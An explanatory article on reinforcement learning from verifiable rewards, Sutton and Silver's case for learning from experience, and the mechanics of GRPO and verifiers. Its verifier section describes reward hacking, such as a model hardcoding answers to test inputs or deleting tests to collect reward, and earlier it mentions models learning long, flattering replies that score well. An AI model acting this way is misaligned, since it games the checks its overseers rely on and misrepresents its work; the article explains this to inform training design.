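# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and the prediction that AI must learn from experience

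## How language models are trained and where the argument for experience comes from

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training AI systems, mostly large language models. These are the neural networks that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task many times, a computer program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a result is correct without human review. OpenAI released o1, the model that brought the approach to public notice, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

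Those releases came during an older debate about how AI should learn. Richard Sutton and David Silver are two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning by trial and error which actions earn more reward. They hold that AI which learns from human data (text and other material that people produce, including their ratings of a model's answers) will reach a limit, and that AI which learns from the results of its own actions will overtake it. RLVR seems to be a step toward what they predict. It is harder to say how much it proves, partly because the prediction combines several claims: that useful human data are running short, that imitation cannot get past what people already know, that experience will become the main source of improvement, and that language models are the wrong thing to build on.

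Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta. In its announcement of the 2024 Turing Award, the computing society ACM credited him and Andrew Barto with the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning, in work that began in the 1980s. In 2026 he and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, in The Indian Express, describes the lab as a bet on agents that learn continuously from their surroundings.

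Silver, another former student of Sutton's, joined DeepMind soon after its founding in 2010. He worked on its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and later on Google's Gemini language models (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*). He has since left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Both men now run companies that depend on the prediction coming true, so they have an interest in arguing for it, while the laboratories that sell language models have the opposite interest.

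### What people put into a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits a very large body of mostly human writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a web page reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network, after the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05. The penalty is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. At a probability of 0.6, it would be about 0.5. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "Paris" slightly more likely in similar contexts.

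The network learns grammar, the names of capitals, and a good deal about how arguments run and how computer code fits together, without anyone programming them in. It learns them because they help it predict what comes next in a text, where the correct answer at every step is whatever a person wrote. The result is a base model, and practically everything in it came from the people who wrote the books, websites and forum posts it was trained on.

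A base model continues text. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. The laboratory then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more select set of examples. People write requests and the replies they would want to see, and the network trains on predicting each reply token by token, with the same penalty as before. (Laboratories now also have models write many of these demonstrations, though those models learned from human text themselves.) At this stage people supply both the words and a judgement about what a good reply looks like. Someone has to be able to write the reply, however, so a person who can't prove a theorem can't demonstrate the proof.

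Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that judging a reply is easier than writing one. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the laboratory trains a second network, the reward model, to score replies so that the gap between two scores matches how often people prefer one reply to the other. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

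In RLHF the model learns by trial and error from text it wrote itself, but the standard of success still comes from people, through a reward model that imitates human raters. The imitation is imperfect, and with enough training the language model will find replies that score well without being good, such as long and flattering ones. Even a perfect reward model would only capture what raters think when they read a reply, and a rater may well prefer a neat bug fix without ever running the program. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that runs the code or compares the final answer with the known one. People still choose the problems and write the checks.

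### Reinforcement learning and the bird feeder

Sutton often uses squirrels to explain reinforcement learning. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a squirrel's reward might have to do with getting nuts. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that a squirrel can always get into your bird feeder, whatever you put in its way. The feeder example illustrates the field's whole vocabulary reasonably well.

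The squirrel is the agent and the garden is its environment. At each moment the squirrel receives an observation (what it sees, what its feet feel), takes an action (a step, a jump) and sometimes gets a reward. Reaching the nuts brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. The policy is the squirrel's way of choosing an action in each situation. Suppose that from the fence it jumps for the feeder half the time, which works one time in five, and creeps along the washing line the other half, which works four times in five. A fall ends the attempt. The value of being on the fence is the reward the squirrel can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, which is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The value function gives such a number for every situation. With practice the policy shifts toward the washing line, and the value of the fence rises toward 0.8.

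Most problems take more than one step, and rewards further off usually count for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard symbols: π for the policy, V for value and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a situation is the average, over many attempts, of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ at 0.9, the ground, one step before the fence, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the squirrel's original policy. Now let it climb on to the shed roof instead, a spot from which earlier attempts succeeded four times in five. Its prospects have gone from 0.45 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and that rise of 0.27 can reinforce the climb at once, before the squirrel has touched a nut. This is temporal difference learning, one of the techniques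 for which Sutton is famous. He gave Patel the same account of chess: taking an opponent's piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

The agent may also have a world model, a learned prediction of what will follow from its actions. The squirrel expects the washing line to sag and to hold. If the gardener greases the line, the prediction fails, and the squirrel learns something even though it gets no nuts. Sutton stresses that an agent learns its world model from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that information. An agent with a good world model can plan, as when the squirrel imagines a jump before risking it.

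Sutton's lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* define experience as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. He does not count supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct output, as learning from experience, because it depends on "special training data". Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations are both supervised in this sense.

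These terms fit a language model loosely. The model is the agent, each token it writes is an action, the observation is the request plus everything written so far, and the policy is the probabilities the network gives to each possible next token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. Sutton argues that language models have no world model, because they predict what a person would say and not what will happen. Patel, who was interviewing him, argued that they do. A laboratory normally freezes a model's weights before releasing it, whereas the agent Sutton has in mind has no separate training phase and keeps learning for as long as it acts. He uses the term "continual learning" for this reluctantly, because he thinks all learning is continual.

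### "The Bitter Lesson" and its two readings

The best-known source of Sutton's suspicion of human data is his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, he reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use ever more computation beat, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Within a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding expert knowledge is the obvious way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, the available computation grows enormously, and methods that can't use it fall behind. The lesson is bitter for researchers because they see a crude approach beat the one they were fond of.

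Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed features such as edges for networks that learn their own. In Sutton's account, the built-in knowledge helped at first each time and pleased the researchers who added it, but then it stopped helping and even got in the way. The winning methods were search and learning, which seem to him to be the two that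 scale without limit.

Sutton's evidence is a set of historical cases that he picked himself. He gives no figures and doesn't look for counterexamples. He grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but argues that they do in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and because people become attached to their approach. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AIs do the research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about the past seventy years that needn't apply to the next seventy.

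Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as something like scripture among researchers working on the most advanced language models. They ask whether a new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve automatically as computation grows, and they take for granted that their own models are. The assumption is understandable, because pretraining has one simple objective and uses very little hand-written knowledge of language, and its results have improved with scale for years.

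Sutton told Patel that language models use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. If so, they would be another example of the bitter lesson, in which methods that rely on human knowledge lose to methods that learn using more computation. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they were both a positive and a negative example. The positive part was that computation could make use of the whole internet. But he said the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than anything people have stored there, so a method that relies on it must eventually stall.

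Sutton's essay can be used to support either side. It counts modern speech recognition as a success, and those networks learned from huge training sets, which in practice were recordings of people and transcripts that people had made. This suggests that learning from human data is fine, and that methods fail when they rely on researchers' own theories of the domain. But the essay closes by calling for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a base model contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

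In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) points out this gap. Sutton's essay warns researchers against using their knowledge of the domain but doesn't account for the knowledge in the training data. This problem is easy to miss in chess and Go because a program can generate unlimited games, whereas people have to write the texts that language models learn from. Rogers argues that scaling has therefore increased the dependence on human knowledge. Rogers also compares selecting training data to do well on particular benchmarks to writing patterns by hand in early AI, with hundreds of examples now replacing each pattern. Unlike Sutton, Rogers concludes that better models of human knowledge will always need better human contributions, which no equivalent of self-play will supply.

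Karpathy, who began on the language-model side of the argument, concedes part of the complaint. According to the summary in TBPN Digest (2025), he agrees that people shape every stage, including the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and the reward design, so the field has no single clean algorithm that it could set loose in the world. The point about reward design is awkward for RLVR, which starts with a base model trained on human text and then spends its computation on the model's own attempts. When Patel proposed such a mixture, Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge and adding the scalable method later is not a mistake in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that people lock themselves into the human-knowledge approach and others with a more scalable method overtake them, though he admitted that he was speculating.

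## What the advocates of experience predicted, and when

In April 2025, five months before Sutton gave Patel that answer, he and Silver took a milder position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They argued that AI was about to enter a new period. They divide its recent history into an era of simulation, when reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with precisely defined rewards but didn't extend to open-ended real ones, and an era of human data, when language models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They expect the era of experience to combine breadth with that ability.

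The paper makes the plateau, ceiling and experience claims so close together that they are easy to read as one. The dead-end claim, that language models are the wrong foundation, comes from the interview with Patel. Different evidence bears on each of the four claims.

### The claims in the joint paper

Silver and Sutton's plateau claim is that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge people can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". They write that AI developers have used up most of the high-quality sources or soon will, and that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data" is "demonstrably slowing".

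They give no measurement to support "demonstrably". Returns to pretraining have always diminished in the sense that each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous data and computation. A slowdown would mean that each multiple brings smaller gains than before, or that the same gains have become too expensive to pursue. Their notion of quality also shifts as agents improve. They mean sources that can still improve a strong agent, so the supply shrinks as agents get stronger, even if people keep writing as much as ever.

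The plateau claim would have been weakened if successive base models, each several times larger than the last, had kept improving at the old pace on fixed tests of mathematics and code without reinforcement learning. It would also have been weakened if a large new stock of human material, such as work that specialists were paid to write out, had improved the strongest models. The first is hard to observe from outside because the claim was about progress "solely" from supervised learning. Companies that sell models have no reason to stop at the supervised stage, so the yearly improvement in their products mixes the two kinds of training. By July 2026 Sutton no longer described the limit as "approaching". 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), reported that he said in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the method had now reached its limit and that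 many high-quality sources were gone.

The ceiling claim would matter even if the supply of text were endless. Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that the approach "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, because existing data can't capture theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Their example is an agent trained to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each explanation to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results.

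That wording is hedged with "in isolation" and "likely", but a later passage on reinforcement learning from human ratings is not. There, Silver and Sutton write that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The argument is also a little different, because it concerns raters, who will mark down a better strategy if they don't see why it is better. An agent could therefore be limited both by the text it learned from and by the people who score it.

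A model trained only on human text that regularly produced correct results nobody had known would have refuted the ceiling claim. The example of the spirits suggests a cleaner experiment, which is to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it arrives at what people discovered afterwards. In either case, it matters who picks out the correct results. In a talk in June 2026, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises, Sutton described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A generative model produces the variations, but if it writes ten thousand proofs and a mathematician picks out the one that works, the mathematician has done the evaluating.

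The ceiling claim doesn't rule out a discovery by a language model with a verifier attached. In the same talk, Sutton listed systems he considers capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof (DeepMind's theorem-proving program) and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model. A new theorem from a model trained with reinforcement learning is roughly what Silver and Sutton would expect, so it isn't evidence against the claim.

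The advocates' real forecast is that experience will become the main way AI improves and will "ultimately dwarf" the human data that today's systems learn from. They argue that human data are a fixed stock and that an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of producing more, whereas the data from its own interaction with its environment get better as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks formal proofs.

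By that count, one system's experience already far exceeded its human data before the paper came out, though the count covers only formal proofs. Volume is also a poor guide to improvement, since a system may learn very little from its millionth proof of a similar kind. A sketch in the paper plots a different measure, the share of the field's total effort and computation that goes to reinforcement learning. These measures could easily differ. For example, a laboratory might spend half its computation on trial and error and still get most of its progress from better pretraining data.

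It would count against the experience claim if laboratories could cut reinforcement learning and lose little, or if the gains from it flattened while human data kept improving models. It is harder to say by when this would have to happen. Silver and Sutton call the transition "imminent" and put AI "at the cusp" of it, but "ultimately" sets no date, so no particular year can prove them wrong. They also expect the new agents to learn over long streams of interaction, act on the world directly, take their rewards from it and plan in terms of it. A large volume of self-generated text would fall well short of that.

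### What Sutton told Patel

In the interview of 26 September 2025, Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and the laboratory can then train it on experience. Most people at the language-model laboratories would recognise this view. Sutton disagreed because he thought language models have no goal, and that without a goal nothing makes one answer better than another. He said that trying to do without one was "exactly starting in the wrong place".

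This is the dead-end claim, and it covers language models with reinforcement learning added. The phrase "dead end" is Patel's, from his headline. In his introduction, he gives what he calls a steel man of Sutton's position: no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job, so a new architecture will make them obsolete. The Indian Express has since counted Sutton, along with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, among researchers who think language models are a dead end.

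Silver and Sutton don't make this claim in their joint paper, and one sentence in it suggests the opposite. They believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation" for the breakthroughs they describe. "Today's technology" could mean neural networks, fast computers and reinforcement learning without any language model, but that reading is strained. They also write that the transition may have started "even for" large language models, and they describe an agent that uses a language model's computations to choose its actions while planning. They object to what language models have learned from, but they don't call for abandoning the models.

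The paper and the interview also set different standards for learning. In a footnote to the paper, Silver and Sutton allow an agent to adapt by any means, including "in-context", where a model with frozen weights uses feedback in the text in front of it. Patel raised this kind of adaptation in the interview, with the example of a model that notices halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton wasn't satisfied and insisted that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that their weights never change, and he treated this as decisive.

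The paper and Sutton's interview with Patel also differ on mathematics, which is the paper's first example of the transition to experience. Patel pointed out that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method shouldn't extend to other domains. Sutton answered that mathematical problems are different because finding a proof is computation, much like ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds to it. The two positions are compatible, but Sutton's answer means that he had discounted success in mathematics as evidence for language models before most of that success arrived.

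The best evidence against the dead-end claim would be a system built on a language model that keeps learning during use, on tasks where no program can check the answer, and does at least as well as an agent that began without human text. The absence of an agent that does better would be weaker evidence, since Sutton expects such agents to overtake language models eventually and gave no date.

His remarks since then are somewhat softer. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing scientific breakthrough and amounted to perhaps 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence, and that they "might be at risk" once agents could really learn continually. Javed, who appeared with him, accepted any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But Javed doubted that anyone could convert an existing model, and would instead train a new foundation model from scratch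 with algorithms that also learn how to learn. On that view, the problem is how laboratories train language models today, and a large pretrained network could still be the starting point.

Silver, by contrast, seems to be betting that AI can learn from experience alone. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes his company as scaling reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data", though this is an investor's description. Betting on experience doesn't commit him to the view that language models with reinforcement learning will fail.

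### Prediction or description

Silver and Sutton's joint paper came out in April 2025, seven months after o1 and three after DeepSeek-R1, so on reinforcement learning for mathematics it described something that had already happened rather than predicting it. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, was reporting on the paper by the 24th of that month. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as an early case and quote its claim that the model develops problem-solving strategies by itself when given the right incentives. They also say that the transition "may have already started".

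The rest was still a forecast in April 2025. Nobody had shown that trial and error would become the main source of improvement, or that it would spread from proofs and games to the cases they imagine, such as a health assistant that takes its reward from a user's heart rate and sleep, or a science agent that takes it from measurements of a new material. In February 2026, when RLVR was more than a year old, Sutton still didn't appear to think the change had come. The abstract of his talk that month, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), describes AI "today" as learning from human data and the AI "of the future" as learning from experience.

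*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) appeared in May 2021, more than three years before o1, which is early enough to count as a real prediction. Sutton was one of its four authors, all then at DeepMind. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to see dirty plates, remember where things are, and follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess. In a rich enough world, even a reward of +1 for every round pebble could lead an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help it, and found a corporation that collects pebbles.

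"Reward is Enough" argues that even where human data are plentiful, imitation may still be "limited in scope to the behaviours already known and exhibited by humans". It adds that learning from a fixed data set may only be enough for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. The paper acknowledges the early success of large language models, citing the GPT-3 paper of 2020, but suggests that language modelling "by itself may not be sufficient" for the full range of linguistic abilities. It thus made the ceiling claim four years before the joint paper, with much the same reasoning but slightly more caution.

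Silver and colleagues also make the experience claim, but much more loosely. They conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they name no algorithm or date. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it without specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argued that reward maximisation fails to explain many of the abilities Silver and colleagues list, including language and imitation.

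The complaint about vagueness seems fair for the main hypothesis but not for the ceiling claim, which can be tested. Sutton more or less conceded the vagueness in an interview transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). When the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked why the paper didn't explain how to build internal models, Sutton replied that it couldn't, because it was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Such a hypothesis fits both an agent that starts from nothing and a language model with reinforcement learning on top, so DeepSeek-R1 is little evidence for it.

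Silver and colleagues didn't argue that text would run short, and they accepted that designers can build knowledge into an agent in advance. Animals are born with the same sort of knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They expected such knowledge to play a small role in rich environments, partly because useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. Pretraining has arguably turned out to be a fairly easy way to construct a lot of it.

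Sutton's 2019 essay states a general rule, which he later applied to language models. His Alberta Plan of 2022 is a research programme in twelve steps. As he described it to Sequoia Capital, the second step is continual deep learning, and the later ones concern how an agent finds its own abstractions. The plan shows that, well before RLVR, he thought continual learning was missing, but it can't be judged true or false as a forecast can. Neither the essay nor the 2021 paper describes the method that the laboratories settled on, which is to pretrain on human text and then reinforce answers that a program can check.

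### Why the claims can come apart

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model by trial and error on problems with known answers, and its score on new problems doubles. The extra ability came from the model's own attempts, which supports the experience claim. But trial and error only gets going if some attempts succeed. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 64 rollouts have a 47 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is less than one in fifteen thousand, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. The higher success rate comes mostly from human text. The result therefore also weakens the dead-end claim, because the foundation that Sutton rejects made the experience useful. This was Patel's point about getting answers right some of the time.

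The plateau claim could be right and the experience claim wrong if laboratories got further gains from synthetic data, which is training text that models write according to a recipe people design. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this was "just a big mistake", and Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. His point was that people still decide which synthetic data are good, so human expertise still limits progress. That may be so, but there could be enough expertise to keep progress going for years. Conversely, the plateau claim would be wrong if someone found a great new supply of human data, but trial and error might still improve models faster.

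Sutton answers the argument about the base model with an example from Go. AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned by playing itself, and it beat the best human players. In 2016 that was excellent evidence that learning from experience works when it builds on human knowledge. AlphaZero then started from the rules alone and, according to Patel, would beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton attributed the improvement to dropping human knowledge and learning directly from experience. So a system that starts from human knowledge can work very well and still lose later to one that doesn't. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. None of this is true of most of the work people want from a language model.

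## How training on checkable answers works

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a language model's attempt can be judged right or wrong almost as clearly as a game of Go can be judged won or lost. RLVR uses these verdicts to adjust the model's weights in thousands of small steps, each simple enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

A training problem might ask how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning and then put its final answer in a marked place. The model writes eight attempts, or rollouts, which differ because the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the network gives. One rollout might factorise 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply 4 × 3 × 2, while another lists the divisors one by one and misses a few. The verifier checks only the final answer,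 returning a reward of 1 if it matches 24 and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful rollouts become a little more likely and those in the failed ones a little less likely.

Training tries to raise the expected reward. In a slightly shortened version of the form that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives, this is

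J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, o for a rollout the model writes with those weights, y for the known answer and R for the verifier. E means the average over all training problems and all the rollouts the model might write. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is the model's success rate. The reward doesn't show which token to change, so the algorithm has to estimate from a sample of rollouts which way to move the weights.

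The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout number i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of all the rewards in the group. GRPO then looks for weights that make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over problems:

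(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π, π_ref)

G is the number of rollouts in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and t is a token's position in it. The ratio ρᵢₜ (rho) is that token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. Raising it increases the total if the advantage is positive and reduces the total if the advantage is negative, so the algorithm makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely.

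The rest of the formula helps keep training stable. The "clip" function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the researchers choose. Taking the smaller of the two products removes any gain from pushing a token's probability past that limit based on one group. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model π has drifted from a reference copy π_ref, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Many later versions omit this penalty to let the model explore more freely.

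### Eight rollouts, two of them right

If two of the eight rollouts reach 24, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a token in a successful rollout adds 1.73 to the sum at first and at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, once it has become 1.2 times as likely. Making the token even more likely doesn't increase the sum further in this step. A successful rollout's advantage is larger when success is rarer. If only one rollout in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been right, each would have had an advantage of just +0.38, and the single failure would have had −2.65.

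Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If a successful rollout miscounts the divisors, then starts again and corrects the mistake, the update makes both the miscount and the correction more likely. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the useful tokens from the useless ones, because miscounts appear more often in failed rollouts.

This is a cruder way to assign credit than Sutton's temporal difference learning, in which a squirrel that has reached the shed roof already knows its prospects have improved, before any reward arrives. Older training methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO simplifies, do something similar. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written reply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's preprint on the model of that name, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is usually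 about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of computation, and its predictions are very hard to make because the later part of a long reply may contradict the beginning.

The same preprint compares the two algorithms on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO has a setting, λ (lambda), that controls how much it relies on the value model's running predictions instead of the final result. At the usual setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the predictions serve only as a baseline, it nearly matched GRPO. In that test, at least, relying on predictions made partway through a rollout seems to have hurt performance overall.

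### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts miss the answer, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model learns nothing from the eight attempts. If the formula includes the KL penalty, the update only moves the model back toward the reference copy. The same thing happens when all eight succeed. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a version of the algorithm that discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

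So RLVR learns only from problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested a case at the hard end. They used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. Their starting model had seen extra Q text in pretraining but solved none of the 136 test problems. GRPO raised the share of its answers that were valid Q from 3 to 89 percent, but it still solved only 5.0 percent of the problems. The reward gave partial credit for each test passed, so the model had learned to collect the easy part of the reward without solving most problems. In other runs, they put two solved examples, drawn from a few dozen, in front of half the training prompts and reduced that share to zero during training. The resulting model solved 26.3 percent of the problems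 without any examples at test time.

Another remedy uses a model that has already been through the training. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, this model replaces tokens in one rollout of each group of sixteen, wherever the model being trained is confident and the already trained model strongly disagrees. The replacements stop after the first 60 steps.

### Three kinds of verifier and their mistakes

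Answer matching is the simplest check. DeepSeek's program reads the final answer from its marked place and compares it with the reference. If the software doesn't recognise that "0.5" equals a reference answer of "1/2", it may reject a right answer, and the update then discourages sound reasoning. It will also accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning or luck. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in the training data, with four to eight options each. A model that guesses among four options will, on average, get two right in a group of eight. Those two guesses would get the same +1.73 as the two correct solutions to the divisor problem.

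For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's code on test inputs and checks the outputs. Someone has to supply the tests, and contest websites often keep theirs private. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two such sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, and had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test inputs. It then threw out the tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect submissions.

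Even good tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a program can pass and still fail on an untested input. A program can also pass by cheating. If the tests for a sorting function use five lists, code that stores the five sorted lists and returns the matching one earns a reward of 1. A model that can access the test file can earn the same reward by deleting the tests. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Because these tricks earn the same reward as an honest solution, training will probably reinforce them if they are easier to find. Keeping the tests out of the model's reach prevents the crudest versions.

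A formal proof checker, such as Lean, leaves much less room for this. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests every step against the rules of logic. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. DeepSeek had no such checker for R1 and left proofs out of its mathematics data, because proofs in ordinary prose are hard to check automatically.

Errors in proof checking come mainly from translating the original problem into a formal statement. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so it doesn't catch a wrong translation. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a false claim about ordinary subtraction can become true and easy to prove. If the translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them. Lean also lets users leave a gap in a proof with a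 placeholder or add new axioms, so the training software has to reject proofs that do either.

### From STaR to o1 and Tülu 3

The techniques behind this method are older than its name. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a language model wrote step-by-step solutions, was fine-tuned on those that reached the right answer, and then repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, the researchers gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. STaR learned only from successful solutions, whereas GRPO also makes failed ones less likely. CodeRL, published by Salesforce the same year, used unit test results as rewards for a model that wrote programs, with a second network that predicted whether a program would work.

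o1 showed what a large company could do along these lines. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent. Its score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time to reason before answering, though in both cases the horizontal axis of the graph is logarithmic, so each equal gain took a multiple of the computation. On Codeforces contests the model went from the 11th percentile of human competitors to the 89th.

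OpenAI didn't describe its algorithm, training problems or verifiers, so the announcement is evidence about results but contains little information about the method. Later papers count o1 as RLVR. OpenAI did mention "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its safety tests. It also reported that people preferred the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

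Two months later, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and described it as a simplified form of earlier methods, including Zelikman's. They used it as the last stage of training for an open model already fine-tuned on demonstrations and preferences. They kept the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with checkable constraints.

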